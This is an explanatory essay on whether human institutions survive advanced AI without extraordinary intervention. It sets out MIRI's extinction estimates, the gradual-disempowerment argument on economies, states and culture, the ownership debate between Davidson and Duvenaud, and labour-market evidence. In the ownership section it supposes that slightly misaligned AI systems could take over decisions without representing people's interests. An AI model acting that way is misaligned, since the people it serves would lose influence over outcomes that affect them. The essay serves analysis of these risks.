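# Does a Good Human Future Depend on Extraordinary Intervention in the Transition to Advanced AI?

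## What the claim says and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) may soon be able to do most of the work that people now do. Researchers disagree about what would happen to the institutions that people have built around that work, such as wages, elections and property, and to the values behind them. Some writers hold that these institutions and values will not last without unusual steps to protect them. Others expect societies to adapt much as they did to earlier machines, and a few would not count the change as a loss.

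The pessimistic view is that, without extraordinary intervention, the social structures and values that people care about will probably not survive the transition to advanced AI in a form they would endorse. Someone can accept this conditional claim and still be an optimist, because they expect the intervention to happen or doubt that advanced AI will arrive at all. The condition is easy to overlook, and the usual example is an estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *The Problem* gives a chance of human extinction upward of 90% if there is no aggressive near-term policy response, which is different from an overall forecast that accounts for the chance of such a response.

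The closing words of the conditional also require that the change be one people would reject. Marriage and the vote have changed a great deal in two centuries, but few people want the old versions back, so changes like these would not make the claim true. Much of the later disagreement is about whose judgment counts, that of people alive now or that of the people who live with the result.

### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and the default

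Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than humans can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including science, business and war. AGI would be enough to give employers a reason to replace their staff, but the argument that AI will kill everyone requires a system that could overpower humanity, which in practice means superintelligence. Someone who rejects the extinction argument therefore still has to answer the economic one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come first but warn that substantially superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years once AI can do AI research.

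"Alignment" has a narrow and a wide use. For MIRI, aligning superintelligence is the technical problem of robustly directing such a system at the objectives its makers intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the word for the degree to which any system satisfies what people want, including economies, states and cultures as well as software. In this wide sense, an economy made up of AI systems could be misaligned even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, because the economy might stop providing for everybody else.

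The default trajectory is what happens if firms, states and voters respond to AI only through their usual incentives and procedures. These still include passing laws, issuing fines and voting governments out. Writers differ on how much of this response they include in the default. MIRI's 90% figure assumes that governments do nothing drastic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges both the default trajectory and a "Light-Touch" future resembling today's world unacceptably dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* emphasizes speed, arguing that by default institutions will have no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Assuming more inaction makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about a world in which governments can be expected to act.

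### Four questions inside the word "depends"

The claim that a good future depends on intervention conflates four questions: whether intervention is necessary, whether it would be sufficient, whether it is feasible, and how probable failure must be to justify the word "depends."

Someone can argue strongly that intervention is necessary and have almost nothing to say about what it should be. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose their influence unless something stops the process, but acknowledge that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. These claims are consistent, but even if both are true, they don't provide a programme of action.

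Whether an intervention is sufficient depends on its goal. Scher and colleagues believe that their draft treaty, a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, would have been technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025. That is a weaker goal than securing a good future. They think a halt would also help against mass unemployment, but it would leave existing AI in use, along with any effects it already has on jobs and politics. It would also give new powers to whoever enforces it. They list authoritarian risk among the drawbacks of their own proposal, though they think it is smaller than the risk on the present course. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives this worry more weight and does not count a future as good, however comfortable, if AI or a handful of unelected people are in charge of it. By that standard, an intervention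 could prevent extinction without securing a good future.

The treaty's designers consider verification practical because frontier AI development requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and watch. But they wrote in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist.

The remaining term is probability. Let *p* be the chance of a bad outcome on the default trajectory and *q* the chance of one after the intervention. If the loss is *L* and the intervention costs *c*, it is worth making whenever (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. When *L* is the loss of the human species, that can hold even for a very small *p*. Scher and colleagues use this kind of reasoning when they call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. They may well be right that the intervention is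 worth making. But at *p* = 0.1, there is a 90% chance that things turn out fine without it, so it would be odd to say that a good future depends on it.

The conditional contains the word "probably", so it requires *p*, the chance of disaster without the intervention, to be above one half. Many people who favour precaution have never claimed that. The conditional can also be true when the intervention barely helps, as when *p* is 0.95 and *q*, the chance of disaster with the intervention, is 0.94.

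### What it takes for an institution to survive

Judging whether money or citizenship will survive requires some idea of what they are. Both are social constructs, which means they exist because people collectively recognise them and act accordingly. The philosopher John Searle gives an influential account of how this works in *Human Social Reality and Language*. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys bread only because people accept it as money. Searle calls a function that something can perform only through such acceptance a "status function", and his general formula is "X counts as Y in context C".

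For money, X is a piece of printed paper, Y is a twenty-euro note and C is the euro area. Most money is now an entry in a bank's computer, and Searle amended the theory to allow a Y with no physical X. For citizenship, X is a person who meets certain conditions, such as birth in the country, Y is a citizen, and C is the legal order of that state. Each status carries what Searle calls deontic powers, meaning rights, duties and permissions. The holder of the note may settle a debt with it, and the citizen may vote and owes tax. These powers give other people reasons to act that don't depend on what they feel like doing, so an official who dislikes a voter must still count the vote. Each status also depends on others. A banknote presupposes a central bank, which presupposes a state.

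Such an institution can fail because people stop recognising it, and this kind of failure is hard to miss. Leezenberg (2011), discussing Searle's work, gives the standard cases: hyperinflation follows when people no longer believe in the value of money, and revolution follows when they no longer believe in the legitimacy of a president.

An institution can keep its name and lose its function. The Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries under the emperors, after it had lost most of its power. Suppose that people still hold passports and cast ballots, but the state gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines, and nothing voters do affects it. These people are still called citizens, but it is unclear whether citizenship has survived.

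Searle's theory does not settle this, and his critics have pressed a similar point about money. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, mostly defends him, arguing that we should not confuse what money is with how successful it is, because no currency works well for everybody all of the time and dollars did not stop being money in the financial crisis of 2007. Yet Larue also grants that recognition alone is not enough and that money has to function as money. It is difficult to say where working badly ends and not working begins. In the claim about AI, "survive" should mean that the powers still work, because the claim would be too easy to refute if the word meant only that the labels remain.

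Larue also describes rivals to Searle's theory that don't rely on collective acceptance. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis explain institutions through incentives alone. On their account, a traffic light is whatever people have an incentive to stop at when it turns red. Guala and Hindriks treat institutions as stable solutions to coordination problems. Searle replies that rowing a boat in time is also a stable solution, but nobody calls it an institution. He may have the better account of what an institution is, but the incentive theories seem more useful for predicting what AI will do to one, because they focus on why officials and employers keep honouring a status and whether they would still have a reason to once machines did the work.

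### Which interventions count as extraordinary

Without a test for what counts as "extraordinary", the claim is impossible to refute, because its defenders could describe any success, after the fact, as the result of extraordinary effort. Three features mark an intervention as extraordinary: it works only if rivals coordinate, it requires actors to give up large gains, or it has to come before the harm is visible. Any one of these makes an intervention noticeably different from routine policy, and interventions that combine all three have few precedents.

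Job retraining has none of the features that make an intervention extraordinary. A government can pay for drivers who have lost their jobs to learn another trade without agreement from other countries. It can wait until the layoffs begin, and it collects more tax if the retraining works. Retraining may be useless if AI can also do the new jobs, but that wouldn't make it extraordinary.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is less clear-cut. Its ratification by every country suggests large-scale coordination among rivals, but Sunstein (2007) shows in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States would have gained by making the cuts even if no other nation had followed. The protocol therefore did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by holding back and all end up worse off. It also required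 little sacrifice. A 1987 White House analysis, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The case is mixed on timing. Scientists first explored the risk in 1974 and reported the ozone hole in May 1985, so negotiators had a visible warning, though most of the skin cancers were still decades away.

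By this test the Montreal Protocol was mostly ordinary, and it came from fairly ordinary procedure: an economic study, a Cabinet dispute, a president's decision and a Senate vote. A treaty can therefore cover the whole world and still be part of the default trajectory. But the resistance it met should worry anyone who hopes to repeat it. The Interior Department and its allies fought the American position until Reagan overruled them in June 1987, even though the treaty's benefits outweighed its costs by 100 to 1. Sunstein recounts that American officials saw the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a bad deal, and the United States stayed out.

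A worldwide halt to the training of more powerful AI has all three features. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Participants would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. The halt has to come before superintelligence because Scher and colleagues expect no second chance afterwards.

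Even if every government came to believe in the danger, an agreement to halt work on superintelligence would differ from the Montreal Protocol on ozone, because an American halt would not protect Americans from a superintelligence that somebody else builds. The United States could protect its own people by cutting its use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, since it accounted for almost half of the world's use of them in the mid-1970s.

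### Where AI stands, and the range of views

In December 2026 AI does not meet Assadi's definition of AGI, since people still do most of the world's work, but it has come close in much of the work done on a computer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites research by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found that by February 2025 AI could complete 15-minute tasks by itself and that the length of task it could manage was doubling about every seven months. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and this autumn it found critical flaws in software on which much of the internet runs. It is less capable at physical work, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* still describes robots that outperform people at building houses or packing boxes as a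 prospect. Developers' methods for making AI systems do what they intend, and for checking that they do, remain imperfect.

Views on what comes next fall roughly into five positions. MIRI expects extinction by default if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually over the economy, the state and culture, without an AI revolt, as these systems stop depending on people. Assadi takes seriously an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world that almost no one would have chosen. A fourth position hopes for ordinary adaptation. It is closest to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, while people remain owners and consumers in a recognisable economy. Finally, some people would welcome a world run largely by machines,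 or one whose values differ from today's, provided it was good.

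## Why the economy serves people, and what happens if it no longer needs their work

Kulveit and colleagues give the most developed argument that people could lose control of their own societies without an AI revolt. It rests on six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now produce roughly what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by acting on purpose, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
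3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its profits to influence the law, for example, and then profit from the new law.
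6. If several systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Nearly all of this argument depends on the idea that the economy, governments and culture serve people because they need people. The economic version of this idea matters most, because people who kept most of the money would have a fair chance of keeping governments and culture responsive to them too.

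### Explicit and implicit control

People exercise explicit control over the economy when they steer it on purpose. They strike, boycott a company, refuse to work in an industry they dislike, pay extra for goods that match their values, and vote for governments that regulate all of this. Implicit control doesn't require anyone to intend it. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, coffee reaches a customer because farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas all want to earn a living, and they need not care whether she gets it. She can pay for the coffee because she does useful work for somebody else.

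Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control is the main reason the economy serves people, and that people underrate it because they have never seen an economy without it. Much explicit control also depends on it. A strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters have money to spend on its products. Votes depend less on work, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might stop honouring their votes.

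Being needed does not guarantee anyone good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South needed the labour of enslaved people and treated them very cruelly. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because they argue only that the present system's dependence on people limits how badly it can fail them, since an economy that starved its whole workforce would collapse.

Retirement is a harder case for them. Many retired people in rich countries live well for decades on savings and pensions, although no employer needs their work. But they depend on an economy in which most adults work and expect to retire one day themselves, and no country has supported a population in which everyone is retired.

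The American economy depends heavily on people, both as workers and as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. Labour's share has been a little less stable than this suggests, as official measures show some decline since about 2000. Consumers spend more than they earn in pay, so at least a seventh of their spending must come from profits, pensions, benefits or borrowing.

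An economy could impoverish people without ruining itself, because companies can be each other's customers. A chip maker can sell to a data centre, which sells computing to a mining company, which sells copper to the chip maker. Companies that sell to households would suffer, but no economic law keeps consumer spending at 70% of output. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point at which almost all activity serves AI operations while growth figures still look excellent.

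### Why employers would replace people

Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. A calculator could do sums, for example, but a person still had to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it can increasingly do both, which may leave people without more complex work to move into.

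Many economists would object that people always keep a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every task, its supply is limited, so it pays to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, grants the principle in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, but replies that dealing with people has its own costs. Involving a slow, unreliable human in a production process that runs at machine speed could cost more than the person's work is worth. Comparative advantage also implies only that people could find work at some wage, which may be too low to live on.

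Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would push firms to replace people with AI, the most obvious of which is competition. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, a company that insists on human approval for each one will lose business to a company that doesn't. This pressure affects managers as well as clerks, so people would lose both their work and their say in what the economy does.

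AI is also much easier to scale than human expertise. Training an engineer takes years and produces one engineer, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system and run the copies day and night, paying only for the computing. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that grow by adding computers rather than employees.

Regulation adds to the imbalance. Employers must comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions when they hire people, but face few equivalent requirements when they use AI systems. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year, including $10,000 in payroll taxes and compliance. An AI system that does the same work for $55,000 will replace the clerk, even though the clerk was willing to do it for $50,000.

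The last pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, comes from expectations. If students and employers expect AI to take over translation, fewer students will train as translators and employers will spend less on teaching beginners. The supply of skilled translators then shrinks, which makes AI the better choice sooner. This can happen even if people overestimated what AI could do.

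Some of these pressures are harder to resist than others. A government could remove the tax advantage with ordinary legislation, for instance by taxing AI. It could also set rules for every company within its borders. Competition with companies abroad is harder to address, because a country that restrains its own firms may lose business to foreign ones. An effective response would require rival countries to coordinate.

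### How a smaller share becomes too little to live on

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may get richer, but their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. Price changes can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

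Suppose people start with all the income in an economy. Their income then triples while total output grows a hundredfold, so their share falls to 3%. They can buy three times as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, and far more of whatever AI has made cheap, such as entertainment. But nobody can make much more land. If its price rises a hundredfold, in line with output, people can buy only 3% as much land as before.

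Whether this is a disaster depends on how much people need the things that have become scarce. Let *n* be the fraction of their income that people originally spent on necessities whose price follows the price of land, such as housing and food. Let *P* be the factor by which that price rises and *g* the factor by which income rises. People can no longer afford the same necessities once

*n* × *P* > *g*.

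If *n* is 0.1 and *P* is 100, the necessities cost ten times people's former income. People have only three times that income, so they cannot afford them.

Ownership changes the result a great deal. Suppose wages have disappeared, all income goes to the owners of capital, and people own half the capital. Their income is then half of total output, or 50 times what it was. They have lost influence and can buy only half as much land as before, but necessities take a fifth of their income, so they are in no danger.

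That result assumes people own equal amounts. If a tenth of them own nine-tenths of the human half, everyone else shares 5% of total output, and their average income is about 5.6 times what it was. That is too little to buy necessities that cost ten times the old income.

| Case (output and land prices rise 100-fold) | Income rises | Land people can buy, compared with before | Cost of necessities as a share of income |
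|---|---|---|---|
| Human income triples | 3-fold | 3% | 333% |
| People own half the capital, in equal amounts | 50-fold | 50% | 20% |
| A tenth of people own nine-tenths of that half; figures are for everyone else | 5.6-fold | 5.6% | 180% |

Keeping half of the capital also requires saving. If people reinvest all their returns, as the other owners do, they keep their half but have nothing to live on. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and people spend a fifth of their returns. Their capital then grows by 8% a year while the other owners' grows by 10%, and the human share falls from 50% to about 29% after 50 years and 14% after a century. People would be 47 times as wealthy after 50 years, so they might not notice that anything was wrong.

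The weakest assumption in the example is that land prices rise as fast as output. Data centres do not need much farmland, and companies could build them in deserts or at sea. If the price of land-based necessities rose only 20-fold, people whose income had tripled could still afford them. Duvenaud expects the shortage to come late, after a possibly long period in which most people live in luxury while the machine economy grows. Eventually the economy will have doubled often enough that land or energy becomes scarce again. At that point, he suggests, other members of society might call it "criminally decadent" for a family to keep an acre for itself when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings.

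Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that companies might stop making goods for people, or stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on, because other customers pay better. This argument seems less convincing by itself. In the example, people spend three times as much as they do now, and companies already compete hard for what people spend today. Companies would have a reason to abandon human customers only if making the goods used land, energy or materials that somebody else would pay more for.

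### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson's main reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that the pressures on employers to stop hiring people don't explain why people would stop owning companies. He accepts that people will no longer earn wages, but argues that they own the capital now and superhuman AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. If they do earn wages, these may fall to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly add AI workers by building more computers. Governments could tax anything the systems earned beyond that.

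Davidson also asks why competition should lead to AI systems owning anything. An owner may have to let AI run a business without supervision to keep up with rivals, but the owner can still collect the profits. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", but say little about how this would happen on a large scale.

This is a gap in the economic argument, because the calculation above, in which the human share falls from 50% to 14%, depends on there being other owners who are not people and who reinvest everything. If there are none, the human share stays at 100% no matter how much people spend. Davidson himself suggests two ways such owners could appear. Slightly misaligned AI systems might make more and more decisions on people's behalf without really representing their interests. Or people might come to believe that AI systems deserve to keep some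 resources and pursue their own aims, which would be a cultural change more than an economic one.

Duvenaud replies to Davidson that, however good their advice, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time of the exchange, because these were private companies and rules meant to protect small investors kept most of the public out. Kulveit adds that buying a bit of everything is a poor defence when technology is changing the economy radically, since it is hard to build an index that keeps up. Davidson answers that the same rules would keep out AI systems too. The rules would help the people who are allowed to invest at the expense of everyone else, but the wealth would still belong to humans.

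Kulveit also argues that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does today, when owners already rely entirely on the state. Duvenaud replies that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This seems right. Confiscation might be no more likely in a world without wages, but people who lost their property would have no earnings to live on or to rebuild their savings.

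Duvenaud's historical example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. If so, a group that owns nearly everything before an economic transformation may not own much after it.

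The history is more mixed than that. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family grew immensely rich from its land in London as the city grew. Landowners did well when they held something that industry needed. The comparison is also a better argument that ordinary savers will fall behind than that humanity as a whole will, because the factories that left the aristocrats behind belonged to other people. It gives someone with a pension fund a reason to worry that the great fortunes will be made elsewhere, but no reason to think that nobody will own them. Duvenaud does not claim otherwise, and tells Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to collect a small rent forever.

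Davidson expects only a small fraction of humans to own significant capital, and he agrees that the argument points strongly towards concentrated economic power. But he doubts that the owners of capital would lose out along with everyone else. If developers solve the technical problem of alignment, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what happens to those owners. Both sides describe a future in which everyone else can no longer earn an income from work and needs another source.

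### What the job market shows so far

The argument concerns AI that can do nearly all human work, but researchers can only observe AI that does some of it, and the two situations may look very different. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. One possible explanation is that cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable until too many people are competing for too few of them. Steady employment today is therefore compatible with both the pessimistic view and its rivals. Employment figures are more useful for testing earlier steps in the argument, such as whether employers are already replacing people and whether they have stopped training beginners.

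*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. It finds no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

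Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed groups grew by about 10%.

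The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist with their own work. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between machines that help workers and machines that replace them.

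It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% decline, and called the diagnosis flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In their estimates, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only by about 9 points after they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, the figure is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education might be a rival explanation, or AI might be replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees provide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and make no causal claim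 or forecast.

France shows a similar pattern. In October 2026, the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a study of more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap between the two groups of occupations was 20.8 points for this age group and 3.8 points for people over 50. Employers do not seem to have switched to temporary contracts, because young people's hires across all contract types also fell, by 22.1%, in the exposed occupations.

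The French researchers also looked at firms' actual use of AI. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* describes a sample of about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which reported using AI intensively in early 2026. Since late 2022, hiring of young people had been weaker at these firms than at the others, but their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The researchers measured AI use only in 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they cannot tell whether AI caused it. Fewer permanent contracts also ended, which suggests that people are staying in their jobs and beginners cannot get hired.

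In its early stages, anticipatory disinvestment would look like a drop in junior hiring without layoffs. Cautious employers also respond this way when interest rates rise, particularly in France, where dismissing permanent staff is difficult. If the drop continues, its cause may matter less than its result, because firms that train few beginners now will later lack experienced workers. The French researchers' figures on AI use come from a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms. Genre and Parpais found in that survey that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

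Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The agency used its labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 to compare hiring and job separations across occupations. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with low exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI is more likely to replace people, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main reason young Canadians are struggling to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs.

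Hiring in Canadian jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists, notes that the rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may be correcting for overhiring. Mehdi also says that US tariffs and swings in immigration, among other factors, make any effect of AI hard to isolate. The Canadian age group is broader than the American one and includes teenagers, which could hide a problem among recent graduates.

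Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show an effect, because chatbots can answer routine questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The timing is consistent with AI replacing workers, but headcount alone cannot show why employers cut jobs.

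Despite the global decline, employment in Philippine contact centres and business process firms rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to industry figures in SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*. The industry association has an interest in good news, but its figures are consistent with Revelio's, because a global total can fall while one country gains jobs. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, a company that sells AI to call centres, in which AI handles only 9% of customer support conversations alone and works alongside a person in 76%. A 5% fall in headcount while AI handles so few conversations alone is a poor guide to how many people call centres would employ if it could handle nearly all of them that way.

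## Whether governments will serve citizens they do not need

People who cannot earn a living and own little would depend on the state for their income. Duvenaud doubts they could rely on it. In his interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them to pay taxes, work and fight wars, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to achieve growth. If AI does the work, a government can tax the companies that run it, and if machines also do the fighting, the government needs few soldiers. It then has much less reason to educate its citizens or share power with them.

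Governments with less incentive to grant rights will not necessarily abolish elections. Officials may believe in democracy, and leaving an existing right alone takes less effort than removing it. But Duvenaud thinks that citizens without work would become a nuisance to the state. If everyone lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government, the only way to get ahead is to persuade the government to pay your own group more. He expects many people to become full-time activists, which would make politics unstable and give governments a motive to exclude them from politics. This part of the argument seems weaker, because pensioners already depend on the state and vote in large numbers, and they usually receive generous pensions.

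### Why rulers extended the vote

The historical premise is that rulers shared power because they needed people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on this, concentrating on countries where the rulers themselves extended the vote, and finds the best support for the premise in war. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers could raise mass armies more easily if they offered political rights in return, and taxpayers demanded a say when taxes rose to pay for the wars.

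The evidence about workers is less convincing. By the late nineteenth century, factory owners in Britain and the United States relied increasingly on educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to those in power. But schooling took decades to produce benefits, and as von Knebel points out, those benefits were spread so widely that no single factory owner had much reason to want it.

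A rival explanation is that rulers feared revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the reforms in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden the same way. Von Knebel thinks fear of revolt is unlikely to have been the main cause, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor test, because a general strike or a crowd outside the palace can frighten a government even when few citizens own guns.

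If people got the vote mainly because rulers feared revolt, their usefulness mattered less, but AI could make them less dangerous as well as less useful. Cheap surveillance would help a government find the organisers of a revolt early, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. These weapons may, however, spread to groups outside the state, which would give rulers a reason to keep appeasing the public but would also arm terrorists.

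Some well-known cases fit neither explanation easily. The Soviet Union needed its workers and conscripted millions of soldiers, but never gave them a meaningful vote. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they gained the vote in federal elections in 1971. New Zealand had no pressing need to give women the vote, but did so in 1893, in peacetime, after a long campaign by people who thought it was right. At most, the history supports the claim that states are more likely to give rights to people they need.

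It may also take less to keep a right than to win one. Von Knebel treats the survival of democracy as a separate question and suggests that democracies have lasted because they performed better than their rivals. By one estimate, becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20%. Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, though partly because they choose them more carefully. And they have processed information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not keep track of a whole economy. Von Knebel thinks this last advantage is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let an autocrat manage that much information centrally.

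Only about a fifth of democracies that start to slide towards autocracy avoid a complete breakdown, according to research that von Knebel cites. The same research found that economic development makes a slide less likely to begin but does not help to stop it. An AI boom might therefore protect healthy democracies but do nothing for those already sliding.

### States that live off oil

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments with little need for their people's work, because oil money replaces most taxes. Several Gulf monarchies are rich and have stayed authoritarian, and von Knebel cites evidence that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to backslide. Gulf rulers still provide services to citizens, which helps the rulers stay in power. A similar arrangement in an AI economy would leave people comfortable but with little influence, and von Knebel suspects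 that such autocracies could be the most stable kind because they would be popular.

The evidence on oil is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, rather than comparing oil states with other states at one moment, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one. Many oil monarchies were already monarchies before drilling began. This is modestly good news for today's democracies, which would also enter the AI economy with working institutions.

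Even if oil favours autocracy, the reason may have little to do with whether the state needs its people. Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that elites resist democracy when they cannot move their wealth out of reach of a new government's taxes. An oil field is wealth of this kind. AI wealth is harder to classify, because a data centre is fixed in place but its owner can copy a trained model to another country in hours.

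The Gulf states also show that governments don't always treat people according to how much they need them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have few political rights and can lose their residence along with their jobs. Citizens are treated far better, though their work matters much less to the economy. Duvenaud could reply that the state doesn't need any one migrant, because each is easy to replace, but that does not explain why citizens do so well. Citizens have family and tribal ties to the rulers, who want their loyalty.

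### What competition between states rewards

Competition with other states might prevent even a government that wanted to look after its citizens from doing so. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and co-authors argue that such competition shapes how states organise themselves internally. In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from each other.

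MacInnes presented related work with Allan Dafoe at a workshop in July 2025, and Schaeffer (2025) sets out the argument in notes titled *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. The competitors are states, which succeed by keeping up with rivals in wealth and military power. Competition therefore favors citizens' welfare only so far as it contributes to wealth or power. If competition is strong enough, a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that neglect them.

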